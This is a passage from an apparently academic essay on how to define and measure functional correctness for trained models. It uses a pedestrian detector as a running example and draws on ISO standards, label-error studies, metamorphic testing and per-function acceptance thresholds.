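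With trained models, however, adding is hard to separate from changing. Developers who add 500 images of umbrellas and retrain the detector have added to the data and changed the parameters. Kuwajima and colleagues cite the "Change Anything Change Everything" principle, which holds that changing a small part of a model changes all of it after retraining. Retraining may therefore add the function of detecting people with umbrellas but make the detector miss some cyclists it used to find.

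Several repairs may also work for the same failure. Developers might get the detector to find people with umbrellas by lowering its decision threshold, retraining it on new images or adding a thermal camera. The function would count as incorrect if they tried the threshold first and as missing if they tried the camera first. Classifying the failure by the smallest repair that works would help, but it may be unclear which repair is smallest, since lowering the threshold costs nothing but may cause many false alarms, while retraining on new images may be expensive but cause none.

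The effort a repair takes is a poor guide for another reason. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) examined 386 reported issues from 40 open-source systems. Nearly half of the real issues affected machine-learning components, and these took more effort to fix than the others. The study concentrated on faults in the programs that build models, such as mistakes in training code, and did not test whether weak slices took much effort to repair. But it suggests that a difficult repair is not in itself a sign of a missing function, because ordinary mistakes in training code can also be difficult to fix.

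This criterion is hard to use in a quality measure mainly because an evaluator needs the counts before anyone has repaired the product. Kuwajima and Ishikawa point out that developers generally do not know in advance how long they will have to train a model to make a particular modification, and may not know whether the modification will succeed.

The criteria can give different results for the same detector. Suppose the contract lists detecting pedestrians with umbrellas at night as a separate function, and the training data contain 500 correctly labelled images of them. The detector gives each of the 80 people in the test a score of 0.4 and every empty scene a score below 0.2. Its decision threshold is 0.5, so it reports nobody.

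| Criterion | Relevant fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The contract has a separate entry, and the detector never succeeds at it | Missing |
| Training data | The data contain 500 examples | Incorrect |
| Chance, judged by answers | The detector raises no alarms, whether or not a person is there | Missing |
| Chance, judged by scores | People always score higher than empty scenes | Incorrect |
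| Internal features | The score already separates people from empty scenes | Incorrect |
| Repair | A threshold of 0.3 finds all 80 people without false alarms on the empty scenes | Incorrect |

Most of the criteria favour "incorrect" here, but the majority means little because several of them depend on the same fact about the scores. Without the 500 images or the difference in scores, fewer would favour "incorrect". The specification concerns what the supplier owes the customer, while the other criteria concern how the failure came about or how well the model performs, so there is no reason to expect them all to give the same answer.

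### What the road-vehicle standards distinguish

Car makers face a related problem, because a driver-assistance system can be dangerous even when none of its parts is faulty. The system can still fail to recognise a person when the camera works as designed and the software contains no programming error. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers these hazards and leaves hardware and software faults to an older series, ISO 26262. ISO notes that causes such as failing to perceive the surroundings correctly are particularly relevant to machine learning.

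ISO calls these causes functional insufficiencies and divides them into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), defines an insufficiency of specification as a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour when combined with one or more triggering conditions. One of its examples is a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. The draft uses the term "performance limitation" where the published standard uses "performance insufficiency".

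Insufficient specification and insufficient performance do not correspond to missing and incorrect functions. If the specification left out people with umbrellas, the detector that misses them has an insufficiency of specification, but no missing function under SQuaRE. If the specification included them, the detector has a performance insufficiency, whether it misses all 80 or only 8 of them. A missing function in SQuaRE's sense, one that is specified but not provided, would therefore normally count as a performance insufficiency.

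The boundary between ISO's two categories also depends on what counts as a specification. ISO allows for insufficient specifications in both the whole vehicle and its electronic elements. Suppose the vehicle's specification covers umbrellas, but the detector's training data do not. Engineers who treat training data as a design specification would find an insufficient specification in the detector, while those who treat the data as part of the implementation would find insufficient performance.

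Under the draft's definition, a functional insufficiency must also lead to hazardous behaviour. Engineers call it a potential insufficiency until they have established that it does. A detector that misses people behind a wall beside the road may have an incorrect function under SQuaRE without having a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025, so these terms may change again.

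ISO/PAS 8800, a later specification for AI in vehicles, adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2024). It also proposes a model of what causes these insufficiencies, which engineers use to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. The final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has sections on the chain from cause to effect, classes of root causes, and classifying errors by their impact on safety. It also uses the term "output insufficiencies", which describes the AI system's output without specifying whether the function behind it is missing or incorrect.

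Classifying errors by their impact on safety is different from classifying them by whether a function is missing or incorrect. Missing one person in the path of the car can matter more than missing 80 people on the pavement, even if the single miss is a rare error in a good function and the 80 misses amount to a missing function.

### Diagnosis without a count

Someone who accepts all these objections can still reply that the distinction was mainly meant to guide development, not to score products. Chillarege and colleagues developed their classification to give developers feedback during their work about which part of the development process needed attention. A rough division can be good enough for that purpose.

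Developers of the umbrella-blind detector have good reason to look for a single cause of the 80 misses of people with umbrellas at night. They can check whether the training data contain such people, whether the annotators labelled them, and whether the detector's scores for them fall just below the decision threshold. If they find the cause and repair it without side effects, the overall miss rate drops from 10% to 2%. The same effort on the uniform detector could remove at most 8 of its 100 misses. Its developers would do better to look for something that affects all the slices, such as a poor camera, a threshold that is too high or too little training data of every kind. To decide where to look, neither group needs to know how many functions the detector has. The contrast between missing 100% of people with umbrellas at night and 2.5% of those without is enough.

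This defence is convincing for repair, although it gives up the completeness formula. It also requires everyone to agree on a criterion for telling "missing" from "incorrect" in trained models. Without one, the two categories do not meet the standard set by Chillarege and colleagues, who wanted categories that would be obvious to the programmer and leave little room for confusion, because otherwise the data would reflect the habits of the people doing the classifying.

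A practical solution is for developers to record separate facts about each weak slice: whether the specification included it, how many training examples it had, how its success rate compared with chance, and which repairs they tried with what results. IEEE's scheme already records the class of a defect separately from the activity that introduced it, so this would extend an existing practice. It would also separate responsibility for a failure from the choice of repair. If people with umbrellas were on the agreed list, the supplier is responsible for the failure whether the function is missing or incorrect, but the right repair depends on the cause, which the list does not include.

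Developers can then treat "missing" as a hypothesis about the cause. If they suspect that the detector never learned to detect people with umbrellas, they can add images of such people to the training data, retrain it and test every slice again. A large improvement for people with umbrellas would support the hypothesis, particularly if retraining without the new images did not produce one. If the misses continued, they would have to consider other explanations, such as a camera that cannot pick out a dark umbrella against a dark street.

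## Is there a general criterion for a correct model?

Even with an agreed list of functions, someone has to judge whether each of the model's outputs is right, and then decide whether a model that produces both right and wrong outputs performs a function correctly. These questions are separate, because it may be obvious that a detector is wrong about one photograph but unclear what would make the detector itself correct.

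### Judging a single output

In software testing, an "oracle" is anything that gives the right result for a test case. For the clock, the oracle is arithmetic. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody has yet. Christian Kästner's lecture slides *Model Quality* quote Weyuker's remark that nobody would need to write such programs "if the correct answer were known".

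As a substitute, Weyuker suggested that a second team write its own program for the same task and that testers compare the results. A difference shows that at least one program is wrong, but agreement proves little if both teams made the same mistake.

Almost anyone can look at a photograph and say whether it shows a pedestrian, but nobody can write down the rule they follow, which is why developers use machine learning for pedestrian detection. People can act as an oracle for one photograph at a time, but they are slow and sometimes wrong, and they aren't available to the car while it is on the road. For other tasks, the correct answer comes late or never. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans does not find out which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

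### Errors in the reference labels

Testers usually collect people's answers in advance as reference labels and then treat them as the truth. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), checked such labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked doubtful given a model's predictions, and online workers confirmed about half of these suspected errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

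Newer, harder tests can have more wrong answers because fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions for language models. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The recorded answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and it may be neither a gas nor chemically noble. The exam's organisers later put expert disagreement on similar questions at about 18%.

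Label errors limit how small an error rate a test can show. Suppose a task has two possible answers, a model is wrong in a share e of the cases, and a share q of the labels is wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the model disagrees with the label whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured error rate is

e(1 − q) + q(1 − e) = e + q − 2eq

With q = 3.3%, the measured error rate is 3.3% for a perfect model and about 4.2% for a model with a true error rate of 1%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a model can learn the habitual mistakes of the people who labelled its training data. If the same people labelled the test data, repeating those mistakes lowers the model's measured error rate. A model that reproduced every wrong label would have a measured error rate of 0%, so the test would rank it above a model that was always right.

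Wrong labels are a practical problem, but they give little reason to doubt that right answers exist. The online workers could confirm errors only because a second look at the image or text usually showed which label was better.

### Disagreement and several good answers

Sometimes a second look does not help, because competent people disagree. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses photo-captioning systems. In a competition for such systems, human judges rated the captions, and no fixed rule prevented two judges from disagreeing.

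Developers often settle disagreements by majority vote, which can make a model look worse or better than it is. Suppose three radiologists examine 100 X-rays for fractures. They agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20. A model that matches the majority on all 80, and on 10 of the 20, is 90% accurate. The radiologists cast 20 dissenting votes between them, so each matches the majority on about 93 X-rays on average. The model appears worse than a typical radiologist, but the comparison favours the radiologists because their own votes help decide the majority. If the testers left out the 20 disputed X-rays, the model's accuracy would be 100%. They could also look for better evidence than a vote, such as a CT scan of the same patient.

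Annotators sometimes disagree only because the question is unclear. For example, one may label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian while another labels the same person as a cyclist. A written definition can fix this. Where experts disagree about the facts, a definition can make their labels consistent, but those labels may still be wrong.

Other tasks, such as summarising an email discussion (Kästner, *Machine Learning in Production*, 2025), have many good answers. Testers can still check the output if a rule can recognise every good answer. For example, there may be several shortest routes between two towns, but a tester can measure the length of whichever one a program suggests. No such rule exists for a good summary, so testers use substitutes. The older measures BLEU and ROUGE count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, and newer ones use another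 model to compare meanings. Counting shared words is a crude method. It finds every word of "The dog bit the man" in "The man bit the dog", but none in "A hound sank its teeth into him", which is much closer in meaning.

An output can therefore be correct relative to a fact, a written rule or the judgement of particular people. For a clear photograph of a pedestrian, the same output is correct by all three standards. It is harder to decide what can be concluded about the model after many outputs have been assessed in this way.

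### Why Kästner prefers fit to correctness

Kästner, who researches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that "correct" is the wrong word for a whole model. A conventional program f is correct if its output meets the specification S for every valid input x:

For all valid x, S(x, f(x)) is true.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a program is correct. Kästner and colleagues give the example of tax software. A return is either right or wrong under the tax code, and users would not accept a program that got 98% of returns right.

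Kästner argues that this standard does not suit trained models because nobody has a specification that determines the correct output for every input, and because developers expect any model to give some wrong answers. A developer documenting a routine that calculates tax deductions can refer to a section of the tax code, but one documenting a transcription model can write little more than that it returns the text spoken in an audio file, which does not help a tester decide how many errors are too many. Kästner and colleagues would be quite happy with 30% correct answers on some hard problems, while on other problems they describe 99% as okay but not great.

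Kästner concludes that testers should ask whether a model fits its purpose. The statistician George Box wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. Newton's laws of motion, for instance, give wrong results at very high speeds but work well at everyday ones. Likewise, a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject a trained model. Kästner regards testing a model as validation, which in software engineering means checking that a product meets its users' needs, rather than verification, which means checking it against its specification.

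Kästner's two reasons do not always apply together. Suppose somebody trained a neural network to give the clock's next minute. Arithmetic determines every correct output, but the network might still get some of the 1,440 transitions wrong. Nobody would excuse these errors as normal for a trained model, because a few lines of ordinary code would avoid them. People tolerate errors in pedestrian detection because no known method eliminates them. That limitation does not change the strict definition of correctness, under which a detector is correct if it is right about every photograph that has a clear answer. But no detector meets this definition, so it cannot help a customer decide which detectors are good enough.

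The difficulty does not come from randomness either. Kästner points out that most trained models always give the same answer to the same input, so repeating a test on one image would not average out the error.

"Fit" also has a weakness, because it is meaningless without a purpose and a standard. Kästner gives the hypothetical example of a cancer screening programme in which about one in 2,000 people has cancer. A model that always answers "no cancer" would be right for about 1,999 of every 2,000 people, but useless. Judging whether a model fits its purpose therefore requires asking which errors its users can accept, and how many.

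### Bugs and expected errors

Developers who expect some errors still have to decide which ones to fix. Kästner recommends avoiding the term "model bug", but it is hard to avoid. *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (Santhanam, 2020) explains that there is no simple way to define a defect in a trained model, because the algorithm's statistical uncertainty allows it to identify some cats as dogs. Later, the paper uses a cat identified as a dog as an example of a bug in the model, which might come from an unsuitable network structure or from overfitting, meaning that the model has followed its training data too closely. The two descriptions are compatible, since an error can be one of the expected number and also have a cause that developers could remove.

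In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) call bugs in a model tolerable as long as their share of the outputs stays within a statistical limit. They add that finding another bug is often of little use, because every image has a huge number of near-identical neighbours, and many neighbours of a misclassified image fail for the same reason. They therefore value tests that help developers improve the model over tests that find as many bugs as possible.

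This tolerance can be unfair to the people whom the errors harm. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum warned that software makers could avoid blame by describing bugs as inevitable. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, build on that warning. They argue that the excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where even the best models make errors, and so makes it even harder to hold anyone responsible. Their example is a hypothetical model for detecting skin cancer that should be 94% accurate. If it reaches 94% in use, its developers can claim that they expected any misclassifications. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug instead of admitting negligence.

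Developers can expect a certain number of errors without expecting each one. An accuracy of 94% implies about 60 errors in 1,000 patients, but it does not make any particular error unavoidable. Forty of the 60 might involve one type of camera that the developers left out of the training data. Similarly, a customer who agreed to a miss rate of 10% would have no complaint about the umbrella-blind detector's 100 misses, although 80 of them form a single pattern.

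It seems better to call an error a bug if developers can find its cause and remove it with reasonable effort without making the model worse elsewhere, even when the error rate is within the agreed limit. Which errors count as bugs will change as methods improve. Cooper and colleagues describe this in ordinary software, where people came to see some "inevitable" errors as signs of sloppy work once new debugging tools were available.

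### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two models with the same error rate on the same test data may behave very differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this is common. Many different models can fit the training data and reach the same test score, and which one the training algorithm produces depends partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones, such as pixelated images. The researchers found similar effects in medical imaging and language processing.

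The umbrella-blind and uniform detectors show how much this can matter. Suppose each detector is used in two cities with different weather, and its miss rate in each condition is the same in both cities. The umbrella-blind detector has a miss rate of 2% by day, 100% at night with umbrellas and 2.5% at night without them. The uniform detector has a miss rate of 10% in all three conditions.

| Place | By day | Night, with umbrella | Night, without | Missed by umbrella-blind detector | Missed by uniform detector |
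|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 600 | 80 | 320 | 100 | 100 |
| Dry city | 600 | 0 | 400 | 22 | 100 |
| Rainy city | 500 | 300 | 200 | 315 | 100 |

The overall test score gave no reason to prefer either detector, but the one that misses people with umbrellas is much better in the dry city and much worse in the rainy one. Scoring subsets of the test data separately would reveal the difference only if the data included people with umbrellas at night.

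One response is to define "correctness" narrowly. Ghamizi and colleagues use it to mean satisfactory behaviour on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and use "generalization" for performance on a slightly different distribution. If the original test matches the training data, the two detectors are equally correct and differ only in how well they generalize. These definitions are consistent, but a customer in the rainy city still needs to know which detector works there. Researchers also seem to have neglected that question. Ghamizi and colleagues examined 30 papers on methods for testing models, and none assessed whether the generated tests could improve generalization.

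It is more useful to treat the equal scores as evidence of a gap in the requirements. Once the customer adds a requirement about people with umbrellas at night, the two detectors no longer look equivalent. The customer can do the same for any difference that somebody thinks to mention, so underspecification is a reason to write more of the specification, even if nobody can complete it.

### Ordinary software also lacks full specifications

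If Kästner's argument relied only on specifications being incomplete, it would also apply to ordinary software, whose specifications are incomplete too. Kästner and colleagues concede that practising engineers almost never see the strong formal specifications found in textbooks, and often work with documents that are informal or cover only part of a program's behaviour. Some programs have no written specification. Engineers still talk about correct and incorrect programs without much difficulty.

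Kästner and colleagues reply that engineers can, in principle, supply the missing specification when they need it. If two programmers disagree about a tax deduction, they can consult the tax code, and the answer will apply to every similar return. People can also settle an argument about whether a blurred figure in a foggy photograph is a pedestrian, but their decision does not tell anyone how to classify the next blurred figure.

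This difference is real, but it depends more on the task than on how developers built the software. People also judge weather simulations and hand-written rules for ranking search results by how well they work, since no document lists the right output for every input. Weyuker, too, was writing about conventional programs. Conversely, a network trained to imitate the clock would have a complete specification.

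### Checking part of a specification

Testers can check some requirements without knowing the right answer to any test case. Kästner calls these requirements invariants and describes them as partial specifications. The most useful ones are metamorphic relations, which state how a model's outputs for two related inputs should compare. Kästner's examples include the following, where f(x) is the model's output for input x.

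| Model | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer prognosis | Cropping a scan slightly makes no difference | f(x) = f(crop(x)) |
| Cancer prognosis | Changing one pixel makes no difference | f(x) = f(change_pixel(x)) |
| Credit limit | A higher income never lowers the limit | f(x) ≤ f(increase_income(x)) |
| Sentiment, from 0 to 1 | Negating a sentence "A is B" reverses its sentiment | f(x) = 1 − f(negate(x)) |

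Testers don't need labels for these checks, so they can easily generate thousands of pairs. If the cropped and uncropped versions of a scan receive different prognoses, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. A single counterexample can therefore show that a model violates a requirement, as a single failing test can for conventional software.

Passing the checks proves much less. A model that gives every patient the same prognosis satisfies both requirements for cancer prognosis, and a model that rates every sentence at 0.5 satisfies the requirement for sentiment. Other invariants miss some faults. Swapping a customer's recorded gender can show whether a credit model uses gender directly, but Kästner notes that it can't show whether the model uses something correlated with gender.

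The one-pixel requirement is also too strong if it applies to every possible image. Any scan can be turned into any other scan of the same size by changing one pixel at a time. If no single change affects the prognosis, both scans must have the same prognosis, so only a model that gives everyone the same prognosis can satisfy the requirement completely. Every useful model must violate it somewhere, though perhaps only on images that no scanner would produce. Kästner allows for invariants that hold for most inputs instead of all. That is more realistic, but testers then have to decide how many violations to accept.

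Testers can also specify particular behaviours. Kästner cites CheckList, in which Ribeiro and colleagues list what a tool for judging sentiment should do. It should handle negation and typing errors, and ignore irrelevant text such as web addresses. It should also give the writer's opinion more weight than other people's, as in "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty". Each behaviour resembles a function in the standard's sense, and testers can write examples for each. However, Kästner admits that testers usually cannot identify every behaviour a model needs, and often add one only after noticing errors.

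### Treating the test data as the specification

Kuwajima and Ishikawa's premise that a data set replaces the specification suggests another reply to Kästner. If the labels in the test data are the specification, a model is correct when it reproduces all of them, which anybody can check.

Taken literally, this idea would make a program correct if it merely stored the test images with their labels, even though it could not classify any other image. Wrong labels would also become requirements. If an annotator had overlooked a pedestrian, a correct detector would have to miss that pedestrian too, and nobody could call the label wrong, because there would be nothing to compare it with. The idea also conflicts with how developers behave, since they evidently care about something beyond the data. Cooper and colleagues observe that developers usually regard a model with 100% accuracy as suspect,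 because it has probably fitted its training data too closely and may do badly on new examples.

Kästner mentions the related possibility of treating the trained model itself as a specification that the algorithm has derived from data. The model would then be correct by definition, and the only open question would be whether it was a good specification, which is again the question of fit.

A more plausible version treats the test data as a sample from a larger population, such as all the street scenes that a car will encounter in a certain country. The specification names this population, a rule or group of people to decide which outputs are right, and an acceptable error rate ε. A model is correct if

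P(the output is wrong for a case drawn at random from the population) ≤ ε

This is a real criterion because a given model either meets it or does not, even if nobody has done enough tests to find out. A correct model can still make individual errors, and a model as a whole can still be incorrect. But the criterion is general only in form, because someone has to choose the population, the way of judging outputs and ε for each function, and a different choice can change whether the same model counts as correct.

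### Correctness of the whole system

A system can have a clear specification even if its trained component does not. For this reason, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend starting with the system in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but engineers can require a car with automatic emergency braking to keep a minimum distance from whatever is in front of it. They can then search a simulation for situations where the car gets too close.

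This approach also shows which of the model's errors matter. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and its detector examines 30 images a second. In half a minute, the detector examines 900 images and misses a pedestrian in 30 of them, an error rate of 3.3% regardless of when the misses occur. If the misses are scattered, the car travels about half a metre before the next image corrects each one, which the braking system can probably tolerate. If all 30 are consecutive, the car travels almost 14 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

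Kästner would agree with much of this, writing that whether a model is good enough depends on how the system uses it, and that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable components. The objection is therefore mainly to the idea that, without a criterion for models, there is nothing to verify.

It is harder to work back from the system to a criterion for the model. Kästner and colleagues describe a captioning system with three models. The first detects objects, the second uses them to write 500 possible sentences, and the third chooses the best sentence. The system captioned one photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When researchers replaced the detector's output with a perfect list of objects, the caption got worse. It described a person with glasses holding the teddy bear, although the list contained no person. Kästner and colleagues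 suggest that models in such a system may learn to compensate for each other's common mistakes. If so, improving one component's accuracy can reduce the accuracy of the whole system.

It can also be unclear which component is at fault. The same system captioned another picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender that was not there, though with low confidence. The second model then generated an odd sentence about it, and the third selected that sentence. With tax software, engineers could check each stage against its specification to find the faulty one.

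Captions are also a poor fit for this approach because the whole system's output is as hard to judge as the output of its parts. System-level criteria work best for systems with measurable effects, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Even then, the same model could count as correct in one product and incorrect in another. For example, a detector that is adequate for a shuttle bus at walking pace may be dangerous on a motorway.

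### How the standards for AI systems define correctness

In 2023, ISO/IEC 25059 kept the definition of "functional correctness" from the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 for AI systems. It added only a note that these systems usually fall short of the definition in some circumstances, because "a certain error rate is expected in their outputs". Evaluators should therefore measure correctness and incorrectness carefully, and ISO/IEC refers them to ISO/IEC TS 4213 for examples of measures for classifiers.

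The note seems to treat correctness as all or nothing, but the definition concerns the degree to which a product provides correct results. ISO/IEC 25059 also defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its "level of functional correctness". By these definitions, a model that makes errors still has some functional correctness. ISO/IEC's term is close to what Kästner calls prediction accuracy, so the two disagree more about what to call the result than about how to evaluate models. Both prefer not to call it "performance", which ISO/IEC considers more general and which Kästner notes software engineers associate with speed.

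The guidance for evaluators still relies on the old counts. For functional completeness, the final draft of ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO, 2023) refers them to ISO/IEC 25023, so they should count missing functions in a trained model as they would in an invoicing program. For functional correctness, it cites the same standard but also recommends measures suited to the type of machine-learning problem. It lists testing methods including metamorphic relations, field trials and, for systems that replace expert judgement, panels of experts. These methods address many of the difficulties of judging outputs, but the draft does not explain how to combine their results with a count of incorrect functions. It also sets no thresholds, because they depend on the system. The specification itself came out the following year (ISO, 2024).

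Both documents are under revision. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 (also a draft European standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*) keeps the definition and the note. Its main changes concern topics such as the quality of AI services and environmental sustainability. The draft cites the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 as its source but uses the older wording about correct results and precision, which that edition replaced with "accurate results". Voting on the draft ended on 12 March 2026, and arc42 now lists a final draft as the replacement for the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059.

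The revision of TS 25058 could make more difference. It began on 25 July 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 25058*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO has changed the title from "Guidance" to "Measurement and guidance" and says that the new edition will contain a set of quality measures. A working group has prepared a draft. Evaluators currently have no rule for deciding when a function with a known error rate counts as correct, and the new measures could include one.

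Such a rule would be particularly important for ISO/IEC 26582, a proposed standard for assessing whether AI systems of any type meet functional correctness requirements. ISO closed the vote on the proposal on 30 April 2026. The assessment would use the quality models in ISO/IEC 25059, which define correctness as a matter of degree. An assessor therefore needs a threshold to decide whether a system conforms. Unless the new standard supplies one, the threshold will have to be an error rate that the customer, the developer or a regulator has agreed to accept.

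## Acceptable error thresholds set function by function

If the people responsible for a product agree on an acceptable error rate for each function, every function either passes or fails. Evaluators can then count the failures and use the standard's formulas again, as they would for an invoicing program.

### Accuracy above t

Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, give the simplest version of this proposal. They divide the available data into the cases where the model succeeds and those where it fails. Accuracy, acc, is the number of successes divided by the number of cases. The model counts as correctly implemented if

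acc > t

where t is the minimum acceptable performance. Any other measure can replace accuracy, depending on what the stakeholders want.

Under this definition, only results matter. Lavazza and Morasca compare the model to a disease test, whose users care whether it reaches the required detection levels, not how it works. A model trained with the wrong settings can therefore still be correct. But "precision should be satisfactory" isn't a usable requirement, because nobody can test it.

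This formula uses the same data from which developers build the model, so a program that had merely memorised the data would pass. Lavazza and Morasca call this check a necessary first step. They would like to know the accuracy on everything the environment could produce, but nobody can calculate that. They suggest measuring accuracy again each month the product is in use, and building a new model when it falls below the acceptable level. A correct model could then become incorrect without anyone changing it.

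The formula also has only one threshold, t, for the whole model. The umbrella-blind detector finds 90% of the pedestrians in its test, so it passes at any t below 90%, even though it misses everyone with an umbrella at night. To prevent this, the customer needs a separate threshold for each function.

### What to specify for each function

*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) adapts a template that software architects use for requirements. For each requirement, developers record the test data, the measurement, the condition for passing and the context in which the product operates. In one example, a hypothetical app identifies flowers in a botanical garden. Testers group the pictures by section of the garden, and the model must be right at least 90% of the time in each section during normal operation. A model that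 correctly identifies 95% of the roses but only 80% of the succulents fails, whatever its overall accuracy.

It helps to specify the kind of error as well, which gives five parts. For the pedestrian detector, one entry might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Slice | Pedestrians with umbrellas at night |
| Kind of error | The detector reports nobody |
| Measure | Share of the people in the slice whom it misses |
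| Acceptance threshold | At most 10% |
| Operating conditions | Clean camera, car travelling below 50 km/h |

The slice determines which people the testers count, while the operating conditions describe the state of the car during the test.

Each threshold needs to specify the kind of error, because many measures combine different kinds. The F-score, for example, combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A detector that finds every person but is wrong in 18% of its alarms has an F-score of about 90%, as does one that raises no false alarms but misses 18% of the people. A car maker would be unlikely to treat the two as equivalent.

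The measure must also have a clear denominator. In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) evaluated a credit card fraud detection model. It caught 8,951 of 9,033 frauds and wrongly flagged 10,365 of about 109 million legitimate transactions. The false alarms were about 0.01% of legitimate transactions but 54% of all alarms. As a hypothetical requirement for fraud detection, they suggest a false positive rate below 10%. If this means the share of legitimate transactions flagged, as it usually does, the model could wrongly flag almost 11 million of them and still pass.

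A threshold can also be relative. Brower-Sinning and colleagues require the flower app to identify blurred pictures as often as clear ones. Developers could satisfy this requirement by making the model worse on clear pictures, so the app also needs a fixed threshold.

### Acceptance thresholds and decision thresholds

An acceptance threshold is a standard for judging a model, whereas a decision threshold is one of the model's settings. Suppose a customer accepts a miss rate of up to 10% and false alarms in up to 5% of empty scenes. One hypothetical detector might perform as follows at three decision thresholds.

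| Decision threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 2% | Fails because of misses |
| 0.4 | 9% | 4% | Passes |
| 0.3 | 6% | 8% | Fails because of false alarms |

Lowering the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 makes the detector find more pedestrians. The customer could also turn the first verdict into a pass by raising the acceptance threshold for misses to 15%, but the detector would not find any more pedestrians. Testers should record the decision threshold among the operating conditions, since a verdict reached at one setting may not hold at another.

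### A confusion matrix for each condition

Kuwajima and colleagues propose a fuller specification for a model that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles. It first fixes the mix of test data: 40% from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. It then gives a required confusion matrix for each of the four conditions. The error rates for fine weather are:

| Condition | Pedestrians mistaken for vehicles | Vehicles mistaken for pedestrians |
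|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 10% | 20% |
| Fine night | 15% | 15% |

Kuwajima and colleagues give pedestrians priority on fine days because many are out then. On a test with equal numbers of pedestrians and vehicles, both rows give an overall error rate of 15%, so developers could not specify this priority with a single accuracy requirement. If the model computes a score, they may be able to meet both rows with the same model by using different decision thresholds by day and at night.

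If each rate is a maximum, the four matrices contain eight acceptance thresholds, two for each condition. Separate thresholds also make test results depend less on the mix of test data. The umbrella-blind detector's total number of misses depended on the city's weather, but its miss rate for people with umbrellas at night was 100% in both cities, so it would fail that threshold in any test that included enough of these people.

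### From error rates back to a count

Once every function has a threshold, functional correctness can again be calculated as 1 − A/B, where B is the number of functions on the list and A is the number that miss their thresholds. The thresholds provide the pass rule that the 2026 draft of the measurement standard lacks.

The following table applies two possible thresholds to the umbrella-blind detector and the uniform one.

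| | Umbrella-blind detector | Uniform detector |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate by day | 2% | 10% |
| Miss rate at night, with umbrella | 100% | 10% |
| Miss rate at night, without | 2.5% | 10% |
| Functional correctness if at most 10% is acceptable | 0.67 | 1 |
| Functional correctness if at most 5% is acceptable | 0.67 | 0 |

The uniform detector scores better under the first threshold and worse under the second, although neither detector has changed. A correctness score therefore means little without the thresholds used to calculate it.

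The parties also have to agree on how to combine several thresholds. Suppose a model meets all of Kuwajima and colleagues' eight thresholds except the one for pedestrians on rainy nights. Correctness is 3/4, or 0.75, if each condition counts as one function that must meet both of its thresholds, and 7/8, or 0.875, if each threshold belongs to a separate function.

Either way, the formula weights rainy nights and fine days equally, although fine days make up four times as much of the test data. Weighting the four conditions by their share of the data would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.9. But it would also make a failure count for less just because the condition was rare, and drivers may need the detector most on rainy nights. Weights based on the harm that errors cause would make more sense, although somebody would have to estimate that harm.

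### A predictor of power use

*Entorno para la Evaluación de la Adecuación Funcional en Sistemas IA* (Oviedo Lama, Rodríguez Monje and Piattini Velthuis, 2024) presents an evaluation method for ISO/IEC 25059 based on a minimum success rate for each requirement. Testers run every test case for a requirement many times with different data. The requirement counts as "exact" only if every one of its test cases reaches the minimum rate. The score for functional correctness, from 0 to 100, depends on how many of the implemented requirements are exact.

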